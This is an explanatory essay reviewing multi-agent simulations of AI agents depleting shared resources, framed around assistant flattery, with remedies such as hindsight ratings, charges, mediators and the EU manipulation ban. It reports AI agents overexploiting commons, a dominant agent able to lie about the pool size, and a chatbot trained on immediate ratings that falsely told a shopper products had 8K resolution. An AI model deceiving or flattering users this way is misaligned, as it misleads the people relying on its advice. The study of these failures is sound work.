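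*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Pérolat et al., 2017) applied the approach to a commons that agents harvest. The apple-gathering simulation described earlier, in which larger groups stripped the patches bare, is a similar model.

A game about a shared resource isn't always a dilemma, as Ostrom's meadow showed. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) therefore check each game in *SocialJax*, a newer collection of such games, with a Schelling diagram. For each number of other agents that cooperate, the diagram shows what an agent earns by cooperating and what it earns by defecting.

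These learners start with no knowledge of the world, so they may ruin a resource because they have not discovered that it can run out. That explanation is less convincing for a language model, whose training text includes a lot about overfishing.

### A fishery run by language models

The best-known test of language models is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced. Five agents, all running on copies of the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and then they talk. The fish that remain double in number, up to the limit of 100:

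next stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch)

If fewer than 5 units are left, the fishery collapses. Otherwise a run lasts for 12 months.

The stock holds steady if the group catches half of it each month. With a full lake, that is 50 units, or 10 for each agent. If each agent takes 11 instead, 45 units remain and grow back to 90. Repeating that catch reduces the stock to 70 the next month and 30 the month after. That is less than the 55 units the agents try to take, so the fishery ends in its fourth month. The same happens if four agents take 10 and one takes 15.

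The one-act test shows when overfishing is tempting. If an agent takes one extra unit from a full lake, the next month's stock is 98 units. To refill the lake, the group must then catch 48 units, two fewer than usual. The agent gains 1 unit and, if everyone shares the cut equally, loses 0.4. But the shortfall doubles each month the group delays. By the third month the group has to give up 8 units, and the agent's share is 1.6, more than it gained. So overfishing benefits an agent only if the others will reliably repair the damage soon. An agent that keeps overfishing ends up worse off, so many of the collapses in GovSim probably reflect poor foresight as well as selfishness.

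In the original experiments, only the largest and most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54% of runs. The experiments used models available in 2024, which their developers have since replaced, so the figure is a historical baseline.

Piatti and colleagues found that communication between agents was key to success. They also tried a prompt based on the question "What if everyone did this?" *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the study, gives the wording. Before choosing a catch, each agent reads that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated sustainable amount. Agents given this prompt managed the resource more sustainably. Because the prompt includes the sustainable amount, this result again suggests that agents overused the resource partly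 because they failed to work out the consequences.

Other changes to how agents reason also affect their earnings. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents that tried to predict one another's moves earned a total of 207 in GovSim. The total was 400 when agents instead worked out who should do what from their shared situation and assigned roles. Yuan and colleagues argue that when identical agents predict each other, each only reproduces its own reasoning.

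### Unequal power

GovSim's agents all have the same rights, which is rarely true of companies in a market. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents more power than the others. The shared pool holds up to $120 and doubles each round after the agents take from it, as in GovSim. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind.

In the equal version, all four agents choose at once and can take up to $30. In the boss version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the king version, the last agent can also take everything that remains. In a final version, the king can first announce a false figure for the size of the pool. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, out of five runs for each model.

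| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the six models always preserved the pool when the agents were equal, even though all six were more than a year old by October 2026. This is partly because an agent gains little by taking more. When it takes another $3, it earns 1 but immediately loses 0.75 through its share of what remains.

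The kings' behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest. If the group always left half of a full pool, each agent's share of the remainder alone would be worth 15 a round, or 180 over the game, but a king that takes everything in the first round earns at most 40. When GPT-4o-mini played the king, it took 96% of what was left, and the pool collapsed almost immediately.

In the one-act test, a large provider has more reason to hold back than a small one because it bears more of the damage. In these results, that incentive was not enough to ensure restraint. Across all eleven models Borah tested, the more the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool failed (correlation −0.86). The GPT-4o king, by contrast, took little until the final round, when there were no later rounds to preserve the pool for.

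### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents in a GovSim fishery pass laws. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round, and one that runs out of both fish and savings drops out permanently. After fishing, the agents discuss rules and write them as short computer programs. The system tests each program on a copy of the lake, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority applies from then on. The table gives the share of 40 runs in which the fishery lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, both for these groups and for groups that could talk but not legislate.

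| Lake's capacity | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the first row is only suggestive, because its p-value rises from 3.5% to 21% after Rehm's correction for making six comparisons. Laws made almost no difference to survival when fish were scarce.

At a capacity of 56, the lake yields 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents. A group of five without savings has to lose a member. In response, the agents often proposed exiling someone but rarely voted for it. Across all three conditions, laws whose preview named the agent to be removed made up 17% of proposals, and fewer than 2% of those laws passed. Rehm then took a different law, which agents had passed before its removal clause applied to anyone, and varied when the removal would happen and what voters saw. Approval was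 8% when the preview named the agent to be removed and 55% when the removal was set for the future.

A reserve of 100 units in the group's treasury raised survival at the lowest capacity from 2.5% to 27.5%. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five agents stayed, because they passed laws to share out the reserve.

Rehm used eight models, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. None was among the strongest available by autumn 2026, and the results for individual models come from only five runs each.

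### Getting along with the other agents

A few sentences about how agents regard one another can also change how they fish. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) added such statements to the agents' instructions in GovSim. Different versions described whether agents liked each other, believed each other or were open to each other's proposals. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

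In 10 of 12 comparisons, groups of three agents fished clearly more sustainably when their relations were described as good than when they were described as bad. Compared with no description, describing relations as good helped some models and harmed others. Much of the difference between good and bad relations may therefore come from hostile descriptions making fishing less sustainable.

The same researchers had agents debate questions that have a right answer. Friendly agents were usually less accurate than agents with no stated relationship. In some conditions they agreed more often, but the answers they agreed on were right less often. This makes it harder to apply lessons from the fishery to flattery. Going along with each other can help agents save fish, but it could also lead three assistants who want to agree with the woman to approve a café plan with the wrong rent in it.

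### An energy reserve that agents drain

*Draining the Energy Commons* distinguishes shortage from poor judgement more clearly than GovSim does. Four agents running on the same model each manage a household that produces solar power by day and needs electricity at night. Each household is 2.75 kilowatt-hours short per round, so together they need 11 kilowatt-hours from a shared reserve.

The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started at 30, the level at which it renewed fastest. The researchers varied only the renewal rate, which peaked at 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round in the most generous condition and at 11, 10 and 9.17 in the others. The agents knew the state of the reserve and were warned in their instructions that heavy use could reduce it for everyone. They could not communicate and did not know how long the run would last.

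All three models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, preserved the reserve when peak renewal at least matched demand and overused it when renewal fell short. In the harshest condition, the reserve dropped below the level at which it renews fastest within five to seven rounds. Over the whole run, it averaged 39% to 58% below that level, depending on the model. The agents then had to buy more power from the grid, and heavy discharging reduced how much the reserve could hold.

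The households could have prevented this if each had saved or contributed about 0.46 kilowatt-hours a round, less than 5% of its night-time demand. That would have closed the gap between 11 and 9.17.

The researchers also calculated what purely selfish but far-sighted households would do. A household that values each round's service at 95% of the previous round's preserves the reserve even in the harshest condition. At 90%, it drains the reserve roughly as much as the language models did. The agents therefore behaved like impatient users, without being told to.

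This differs from Hardin's tragedy, in which each herdsman correctly judges his own interests and ruin follows. A commons shared by AI assistants could therefore fail even where the one-act test predicts restraint. An agent may flatter a user even when its provider has a large enough share of her interactions to make flattery unprofitable.

### When users copy the assistants that pay best

In all these simulations, the group of agents is fixed from the start. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, added selection by letting users switch to assistants that had done well for others. They used three games:

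- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the players contribute, while those who don't contribute keep an extra unit.
- In the common-pool game, each player harvests a shared stock lightly or takes twice as much. The stock recovers fully if everyone harvests lightly, and a single round in which nobody does destroys it for good.

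The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all cheaper models in their families, at low reasoning effort. The strongest models of autumn 2026 might play differently.

Each model wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into programs, which chose the moves in all 20 rounds. Half of the strategies came from requests to be collective, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half from requests to be selfish, using words such as "opportunistic". There were 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. The programs had access to the number of others that had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not their identities.

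The same request produced different strategies from different models. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated often enough in the public goods game to keep welfare fairly high even when every player was selfish, while groups of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. But Gemini's collective strategies achieved only about half of the possible welfare in the common-pool game with 64 players, even with no selfish players present.

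The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user's assistant played several games in groups of either 4 or 64. The user then compared results with one randomly chosen user and copied that person's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(other user's payoff − own payoff))

Payoffs in this formula run from 0 to 1, so differences in success have only a modest effect on copying. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time and one who did better by the largest possible margin 73% of the time. A small rate of random switching kept every combination available. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% for the lowest total payoff possible in the game to 100% for the highest.

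| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare | Most common assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Selfish Gemini (27%), selfish Claude (24%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | Selfish GPT (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | Selfish GPT (38%), selfish Claude (31%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | Selfish GPT (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Collective Gemini (43%), selfish Gemini (41%) |
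| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Selfish Claude (38%), selfish GPT (29%) |

Selfish assistants took over in every game with groups of 64, and welfare collapsed. Part of the reason is that each player bears less of the effect of its own actions in a larger group. A unit contributed to the public good returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, if one player in a group of four uses the resource heavily and the others show restraint, the next round's stock is 84% of its full level. In a group of 64, it is 99%, so the heavy user loses little from the damage it causes.

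Willis and colleagues also point to selection between groups. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective users. Such groups do very well, and other users copy their members. The chance that a group of 64 is entirely collective is about one in 18 quintillion, so almost every collective user is in a group with selfish users and earns less than they do.

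The effect of group size persisted when the researchers had each assistant play 16 games per generation instead of four. When they made users more responsive to differences in payoff, collective users generally became even rarer.

Nobody flatters or deceives anyone in this simulation. Users know how well an assistant has served them, whereas El and Zou's audience could judge only from the messages. Welfare still collapses, because each user's gain comes at other people's expense. So if flattery damaged something that many people share, better-informed users would not fully solve the problem.

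The relevant group size depends on the shared resource. The woman with the café uses three assistants, so the four-player games are the closer match when the resource is her own preferences. General trust in AI assistants may depend on many more providers. The simulation also leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs, and communication between assistants. Willis and colleagues present it as a guide to risks but do not claim it predicts how a real market would develop.

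### When too many agents want the same thing at once

Some shared resources can be overcrowded but not used up, like a charging station with two sockets. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. If too many tried, the system overloaded. An agent gained a point for trying when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise.

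Each agent used a small language model to predict how many would go next. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which date from 2019 to 2023, and had at most 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Johnson chose these models, which are tiny by current standards, to represent software that runs on a device without an internet connection. Some agents tended to follow their model's prediction and others tended to do the opposite. In the versions with learning, an agent could adjust this tendency according to its score.

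When the resource had room for fewer than half of the agents, both diversity among the models and learning made overload more frequent than in the simplest version. Identical models that learned did worst, because all seven could make the same choice at once. When the resource had room for more than about half, the ranking reversed, and diverse agents that learned almost never overloaded the system.

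In the most elaborate version, agents could also sense one another and join factions, usually forming two factions of three with one agent left over. This explains the turning point, because a faction of three fits into a resource with room for four but overloads one with room for two. Johnson programmed the mechanism by which agents form and leave factions, so the factions did not arise on their own.

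Two details weaken the paper's claim that cheap, simple agents are best under scarcity. The simplest agents make no predictions. Each tries to use the resource with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents, so whoever sets up the system has to know both numbers. Even then, when there is room for two of seven agents, they overload the resource in about 32% of rounds. The result therefore supports a rule that someone has matched to the resource, but we can conclude little from it about weaker AI.

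The paper also reports that some individuals "profit handsomely" during the worst failures, but its scoring counts staying away from an overloaded resource as a win. With room for only one agent, the system overloaded in about 92% of rounds, and some agents won 84% of the time. The formula for the agents' choices implies that these winners mostly stayed away, so their high scores don't mean they got the resource.

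Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models in groups of three or four. Larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller ones. Coin flips matched to capacity would have overloaded it in roughly 26% to 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson attribute the higher rates among the models to agents reasoning alike about the same recent history and so making the same move.

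The researchers acknowledge that other conditions varied between the runs with larger and smaller models, so size may not explain the gap. The comparison with coin flips is also somewhat unfair because the agents were trying to score points, and they lost as many by staying away when a place was free as by joining a crowd.

Overload has no lasting effect in either study, because capacity resets each round. The resource is therefore more like a user's free hours each day than like her preferences. The point about similar reasoning may still apply to assistants, because three models that respond alike to the same woman will tend to make the same mistake about her rent.

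### A simulation in which trust is the resource

*Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (Malhotra, 2026) comes closest to simulating the kind of resource that flattery might deplete. The resource is trust in the information people share. The simulated agents are people who divide their attention between credible content and misinformation, and the model includes no AI systems.

Trust, T, runs from 0 to 1. If G is the average attention that people give to credible content and M the average that they give to misinformation, then

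change in T = αG(1 − T) − βMT

Here α is how strongly credible content repairs trust, and β is how strongly misinformation harms it. Repair slows as trust approaches its maximum, and harm slows as trust approaches zero.

Attention in turn depends on trust. Credible content takes more mental effort when trust is low, and misinformation takes more when trust is high. Each person also has a leaning towards misinformation, η, between 0 and 1. If everyone has the same leaning and perceives the same level of trust, Malhotra's formulas reduce almost exactly to

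G = (1 − η)T and M = η(1 − T)

These two shares don't add up to 1, although the model gives each person exactly one unit of attention. Rescaling them so that they do would change how fast trust moves but not its direction. Putting them into the first equation gives

change in T = T(1 − T) × [α(1 − η) − βη]

Trust therefore grows towards its maximum if η is below α/(α + β) and falls to almost nothing if η is above it. With α = 2 and β = 3, the threshold is 0.4. A population with η = 0.3 would recover from almost any loss of trust, and one with η = 0.5 would lose nearly all its trust.

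The full simulation adds a social network. People judge trust partly by how credible their neighbours' beliefs are, which keeps the shared stock away from both extremes. They shift their beliefs towards those of neighbours who already think similarly and gradually copy their neighbours' leanings. They can also drop a contact who differs from them and find one who is more alike. Malhotra describes four outcomes and the settings that produce them:

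| Outcome | Repair (α) | Harm (β) | Leaning towards misinformation (η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting high trust | 2.0–3.0 | 0.5–1.5 | 0–0.3 |
| Misinformation dominates | 0.3–1.0 | 3.5–5.0 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Polarisation | 1.0–2.0 | 1.5–3.0 | One group near 0.2, another near 0.8 |
| Mixed | 1.0–2.0 | 1.5–3.0 | About 0.5 |

The first two outcomes are unsurprising, because all the combinations of settings in the first row lie below the dividing line in the simplified equation and all those in the second row lie above it. The settings in the last row fall on both sides of the line.

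The third outcome is more informative because it has a different cause. The balance of repair and harm mainly determines the level of trust, while people's preference for similar contacts determines whether they split into separate camps. Polarisation was greatest when people changed contacts at a moderate rate. They could not sort themselves into camps if they rarely changed contacts, and no camp lasted long enough for its members' leanings to converge if they changed contacts constantly. Camps formed at many levels of overall trust, so a measure that raised average trust could leave the division in place.

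Malhotra also simulated a temporary surge of misinformation. Attention moved towards misinformation, and the population shifted to a state of lower trust and less credible beliefs. In the simplified equation, the stock would recover after the surge if people's leaning was still below the dividing line. The damage would be permanent only if the surge changed what people want as well as what they trust.

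Malhotra did not fit the model to data. In the model, people's leanings change only through imitation and chance, and nobody earns anything by changing them. To represent AI assistants competing for approval, it would need several providers that choose how much to flatter, earn revenue from the attention they win, and can raise η in users they share with rivals.

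## Ways to protect the shared resource

In the one-act test, an agent gains by flattering a user when its share of the later loss, sL, is smaller than the immediate gain, b. A remedy can reduce the gain, make the agent bear more of the loss, or remove the option to flatter. Researchers seem not to have tried these remedies on AI agents that compete for the same people, so most of the evidence comes from single chatbots, laboratory games and villages.

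### Rating advice after its consequences are known

A user who rates advice immediately is partly rating her own forecast of how it will turn out, which the assistant can influence. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her job to open a café. A successful café is worth 1 to her, a failed one −1 and her present job 0, and the café has a 30% chance of success. If a flattering assistant convinces her that the chance is 80%, she expects 0.6 and rates the advice highly, but opening the café gives her −0.4 on average. If a candid assistant tells her the chance is 30%, she keeps her job and gets 0. Delaying the rating until she knows the outcome shifts the advantage from the flattering assistant to the candid one.

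Waiting a year for each rating would make training very slow. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome instead. A second model predicts what the user will do and what will happen to her, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating. The simulation does not use the assistant's claims as evidence about the world, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

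The method was tested on chatbots that advised shoppers about products with hidden features. During training, a language model played the shoppers. As training on immediate ratings continued, the shoppers' satisfaction rose while the value of what they bought fell below zero. One chatbot told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when none of the three on offer did.

Two hundred people then used chatbots trained in each way. Value in the table is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

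| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Honesty lowered the second chatbot's immediate approval by only 0.05 points. If a provider scored these two chatbots by a weighted average of the immediate and later ratings, the honest one would score higher even if the later rating had only 5% of the weight. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Even a small increase could therefore matter.

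Shopping is an easy case, however, because buyers soon learn whether a television has the right resolution and know who told them it did. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes that unfold in several stages over a long period will need a more elaborate simulation. The participants also didn't compare the two chatbots side by side, although users of rival products can.

Later ratings have their own bias. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and persisted with failing projects they had already invested in. The woman may defend the advice to open a café because she has put her savings into one. Liang and colleagues also treat her preferences as fixed, so hindsight corrects her beliefs about the outcome but not any change in what she wants. The penalty on preference shifts described earlier addresses such changes more directly.

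*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized for Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every provider offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. Providers would still rely on immediate ratings for tasks such as coding and summarising.

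They describe three sources for the training signal, in order of cost:

- The provider can score single answers for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict good outcomes.
- It can train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out.
- It can follow people up and favour the kinds of conversation that they regret least.

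Follow-ups are sparse, noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that providers already train on engagement, and that this training also affects people's lives but nobody audits it.

Once a provider trains an agent on later outcomes, the agent has a reason to be candid whatever the provider's market share. But the provider has to choose this training, and the one-act test applies to that choice. A provider with a small share of the woman's questions may have no reason to choose it, unless candour turns out to require as little sacrifice as it did with the shoppers. Ward's shared value prior, which gives agents a reason not to spoil feedback, has the same weakness, because somebody has to build it in.

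### Charging for the damage

Economists often recommend a charge when one party's actions harm others. With b = 1, L = 5 and a share of 0.1, an agent gains 1 from a flattering act and bears only 0.5 of the damage, so any charge above 0.5 deters the act.

A charge as small as 0.6 works only if the regulator knows how much the agent gains. If another flattering answer brings in 3, the agent comes out 2.5 ahead, and a charge of 0.6 won't deter the agent, even though the agents as a group still lose 2. A charge of 4.5, equal to the damage to the other agents, deters both acts. It still leaves out the woman's savings, because L includes only the approval that agents lose. A charge meant to protect users would also have to include the harm to them.

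The main objection to charging agents for flattery is that flattery is hard to measure. Suppose an auditor flags 90% of flattering answers but also 10% of candid ones. The gap between the two rates is only 80 percentage points, so the charge has to exceed 0.625 to deter flattery, and a candid agent loses about 0.06 per answer to the auditor's mistakes. If the auditor flags 60% of flattering answers and 40% of candid ones, the charge has to exceed 2.5, and a candid agent loses about 1 per answer, as much as a flatterer gains.

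Rare inspections cause a similar problem. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010) describes an experiment in Colombia in which villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting from a shared forest. In five villages, they could talk between rounds. In another five, the researchers imposed the ideal limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding it. The villagers under the imposed limit harvested more than those who could talk. At that inspection rate, the charge in the first example would have to exceed 8 instead of 0.5. Companies may be more calculating about penalties than villagers are, but other researchers have also found that an imposed rule can displace voluntary restraint.

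### Mediators between providers

A third party can also change the game that providers play. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, study companies' decisions about what kind of agent to deploy. A mediator, such as a platform on which the agents operate, limits those decisions or changes their payoffs.

In their example, two companies' agents negotiate a contract. Each company chooses a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the negotiation more efficient but moves bargaining power towards that company. These are the outcomes that matter:

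| Choices | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both use strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both use cheap models, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The first company does better with a cheap model whatever the second does, and the second does better with a cheap model and the tool whatever the first does, so they end up in the first row, although both would prefer the second row. If the platform bans the tool, they move to the third row, which has the highest total of the three. The second company loses 0.05 from the ban, so it would oppose it unless the first company, which gains 0.72, compensated it.

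For assistants, the equivalent of the tool might be training on thumbs-up ratings from conversations about personal decisions. An app store or an employer that buys several assistants could refuse products whose providers train them this way. Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that such bans can stifle innovation, that companies may evade them, and that they work only where the platform controls what companies deploy. The payoffs in their example come from formulas they chose, so it shows that a mediator can help, but not how often one would.

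A mediator can sometimes change behaviour by promising a payment that it never has to make. In another of their examples, two companies must use the same communication format but prefer different ones. The mediator promises the first company a bonus if it uses its favourite format while the second does not. The first company can then safely commit to that format, the second follows, and the mediator owes nothing. The promise costs nothing because matching formats are already an equilibrium. Mutual restraint in a commons dilemma is not an equilibrium, so a mediator that rewarded candour would have to pay more than 0.5 per act in the example above. It could threaten a charge instead, and would collect nothing if the threat worked.

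Madmon and Tennenholtz also discuss mediators that only recommend what each company should do. Recommendations help when each company would show restraint if it expected the others to, but not when each does better by exploiting the resource whatever the others do, as in Ostrom's meadow.

### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful commons shared. She and her colleagues found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may do, but none worked everywhere. She then looked for broader regularities and arrived at eight design principles. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás analysed 91 relevant studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found the principles well supported.

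Laboratory experiments help explain why. In a game that Ostrom describes, eight people chose how many tokens to put into a shared resource. Theory predicted a total of 64, the best total was 36, and people who could not communicate put in more than 64. Talking face to face greatly improved the results. People who could fine each other without discussion fined so much that they cancelled out the benefit. Those who talked and chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90% of the possible return. Communication also helped the simulated fishing agents described earlier, but the benefit of letting them write laws was less certain.

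When we apply the principles to preferences, providers take the place of fishers because they draw on the resource, and the people who use assistants are closer to the fish.

| Principle | What it might mean for preferences | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A known set of agents may influence a known set of people | Friends, advertising and social media influence the same people |
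| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Stricter rules for personal advice than for coding, and larger contributions from larger providers | One conversation can cover both |
| A say for those affected | Users help to write the rules | Agents may already have changed what users want |
| Monitoring | Auditors test agents and survey users over time | Conversations are private, and preferences have no unit of quality |
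| Graduated sanctions | A warning comes first, then rising charges | Several agents may have contributed to the damage |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A complaints service for users and providers | Flattered users may see nothing to complain about |
| Government recognition of the right to make rules | Providers may agree on limits | The agreement may restrict competition |
| Nested layers of rules | Households, employers, platforms and states each make some of the rules | Someone must cover the gaps between layers |

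Boundaries are probably the hardest to establish. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the eight principles to data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. A group that owns a supercomputer can decide who uses it, and a data trust can decide who sees its records. Nobody can restrict access to a person's wishes in the same way. But the woman, unlike a pasture, can choose her own assistants and tell them how to treat her. If she could ask for candour once and have the request apply to all three, she would in effect be setting the boundary herself. The opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would protect her only from the assistants on which she had turned it on.

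Monitoring models for sycophancy is already feasible. Researchers have compared dozens of models using the same set of prompts, and Anderson and colleagues want providers to repeat such tests after every major update. Monitoring the resource itself is harder because it means following people for months. Whoever does this should be accountable to the people they follow, or the monitoring could become another way to learn how to influence those people.

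Ostrom's fishers know the water and live with the rules they make. A council of AI providers would also understand its industry, but other people would live with the results. Giving users a vote would correct this, although they might vote to keep the flattery they have come to enjoy. Some votes could perhaps go to people who have gone without assistants for a while or have seen how the assistants' advice turned out.

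Higher layers are needed because no provider can protect the resource alone. Reid and colleagues find that when agents from different organisations interact, neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close some of the gaps in control. They study interactions between agents rather than with users, but a shared user creates a similar gap because each provider sees only its own conversations with her.

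*From Firms to Computation* (2025) connects the principles to the models of selection by treating them as changes in selection pressure that favour cooperation. In the replicator equation, monitoring and sanctions lower the payoff to exploitation. If flattery has a payoff advantage of 0.1 a month, sanctions that reduce flatterers' payoff by 0.05 a month only halve the speed at which candid assistants disappear. The reduction has to exceed 0.1 a month to reverse the trend.

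### The EU's ban on manipulation

A legal ban applies to all providers, so none loses users to a rival by complying. Chapter II of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* identifies the ban's aim as protecting people's ability to make their own decisions.

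The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban applies only when a case meets all of its conditions. The system must use one of the listed techniques. The technique must materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

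The distortion can be either the aim of the technique or its effect, so a case like the GPT-4o update is not excluded just because OpenAI had not intended the flattery. The other conditions still exclude most of what the commons models describe. The ban might well apply if an assistant invents rent figures and the woman loses her savings. But if it calls her plan exciting and leaves out the rent, a regulator would have to show that this was a manipulative or deceptive technique and that it changed her decision.

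The threshold of harm suits serious cases better than gradual ones. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a regulator may be able to count the repeated effects of one system. The ban seems less able to handle effects that add up across systems, because its wording concerns what "an AI system" does. Suppose a harm of 5 counted as significant and each of three assistants caused the woman a harm of 2. She would suffer a total harm of 6, but no assistant would have crossed the threshold.

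### Deciding what counts as damage

Every remedy except a ban on specific practices needs someone to decide which preference shifts are harmful. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies change people's preferences on purpose. Schools try to make children fairer and more tolerant, and public health campaigns try to make smokers want to quit. A charge on every preference shift would penalise an assistant that helped with either effort.

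Protecting people's existing preferences isn't neutral either. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal treatment shapes what people want from work, or how willing they are to speak up for themselves. An assistant that encouraged a woman to ask for the salary her male colleagues get might change her preferences a good deal.

The wording of a survey can affect the answers. In a classic experiment, people liked a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the figures were equivalent. A regulator that asks "Has your assistant changed what you want?" may therefore measure more damage, and set a higher charge, than one that asks "Has your assistant helped you work out what you want?"

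Anderson and colleagues leave most of the decision to the user, who picks the assistant's role, sees its reasons for disagreeing and can overrule it. They accept that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want auditors to check these too. This is reasonable for someone who knows she wants candour, but it does little to help a user who has come to see flattery as objective advice.

A regulator could avoid much of the dispute by starting with damage that people with different values would recognise, such as false statements of fact, important omissions and advice that most users later regret. The missing rent is an example. This would leave out gradual changes in taste, which may be the larger part of the problem, but a charge or sanction needs a definition that both sides can apply.

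### Agreements between competitors

Providers could agree among themselves to flatter less, but such an agreement might serve them better than it serves users. In the illustrative fishery model, even agents acting as one would use up half the stock, so someone other than the providers has to set the target.

Competition also keeps agents honest in the theorems of Collina and colleagues, because a provider can win a user by telling her what its rivals leave out. An agreement to cap flattery would still allow this, but one that prescribed a common tone or discouraged assistants from contradicting each other would prevent it. If providers all trained their agents to pass the same sycophancy test, the agents might also share the same blind spots.

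Rules can favour large companies too. In the example with L = 5, each flattering act by a provider with 60% of a user's interactions causes damage of 2 to its rivals, while one by a provider with 10% causes 4.5. A charge equal to that damage would be more than twice as high for the smaller provider. Charging every provider the full 5 would remove the difference and still deter flattery, but the cost of audits and wrongly flagged answers would probably burden a small company more.

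Competition authorities tend to be wary of agreements between rivals on product design, and whether they would allow an agreement to limit flattery would depend on the country and the terms. Madmon and Tennenholtz raise a broader worry, that intervention may distort a market that would have corrected itself. They conclude that regulators need ways to tell when mediation is warranted, and suggest including affected outsiders as players when modelling its effects. For AI assistants, those outsiders would include the users. With a public limit on flattery, providers would not have to negotiate one with their rivals, and they could still compete on price, accuracy and candor beyond what the limit required.
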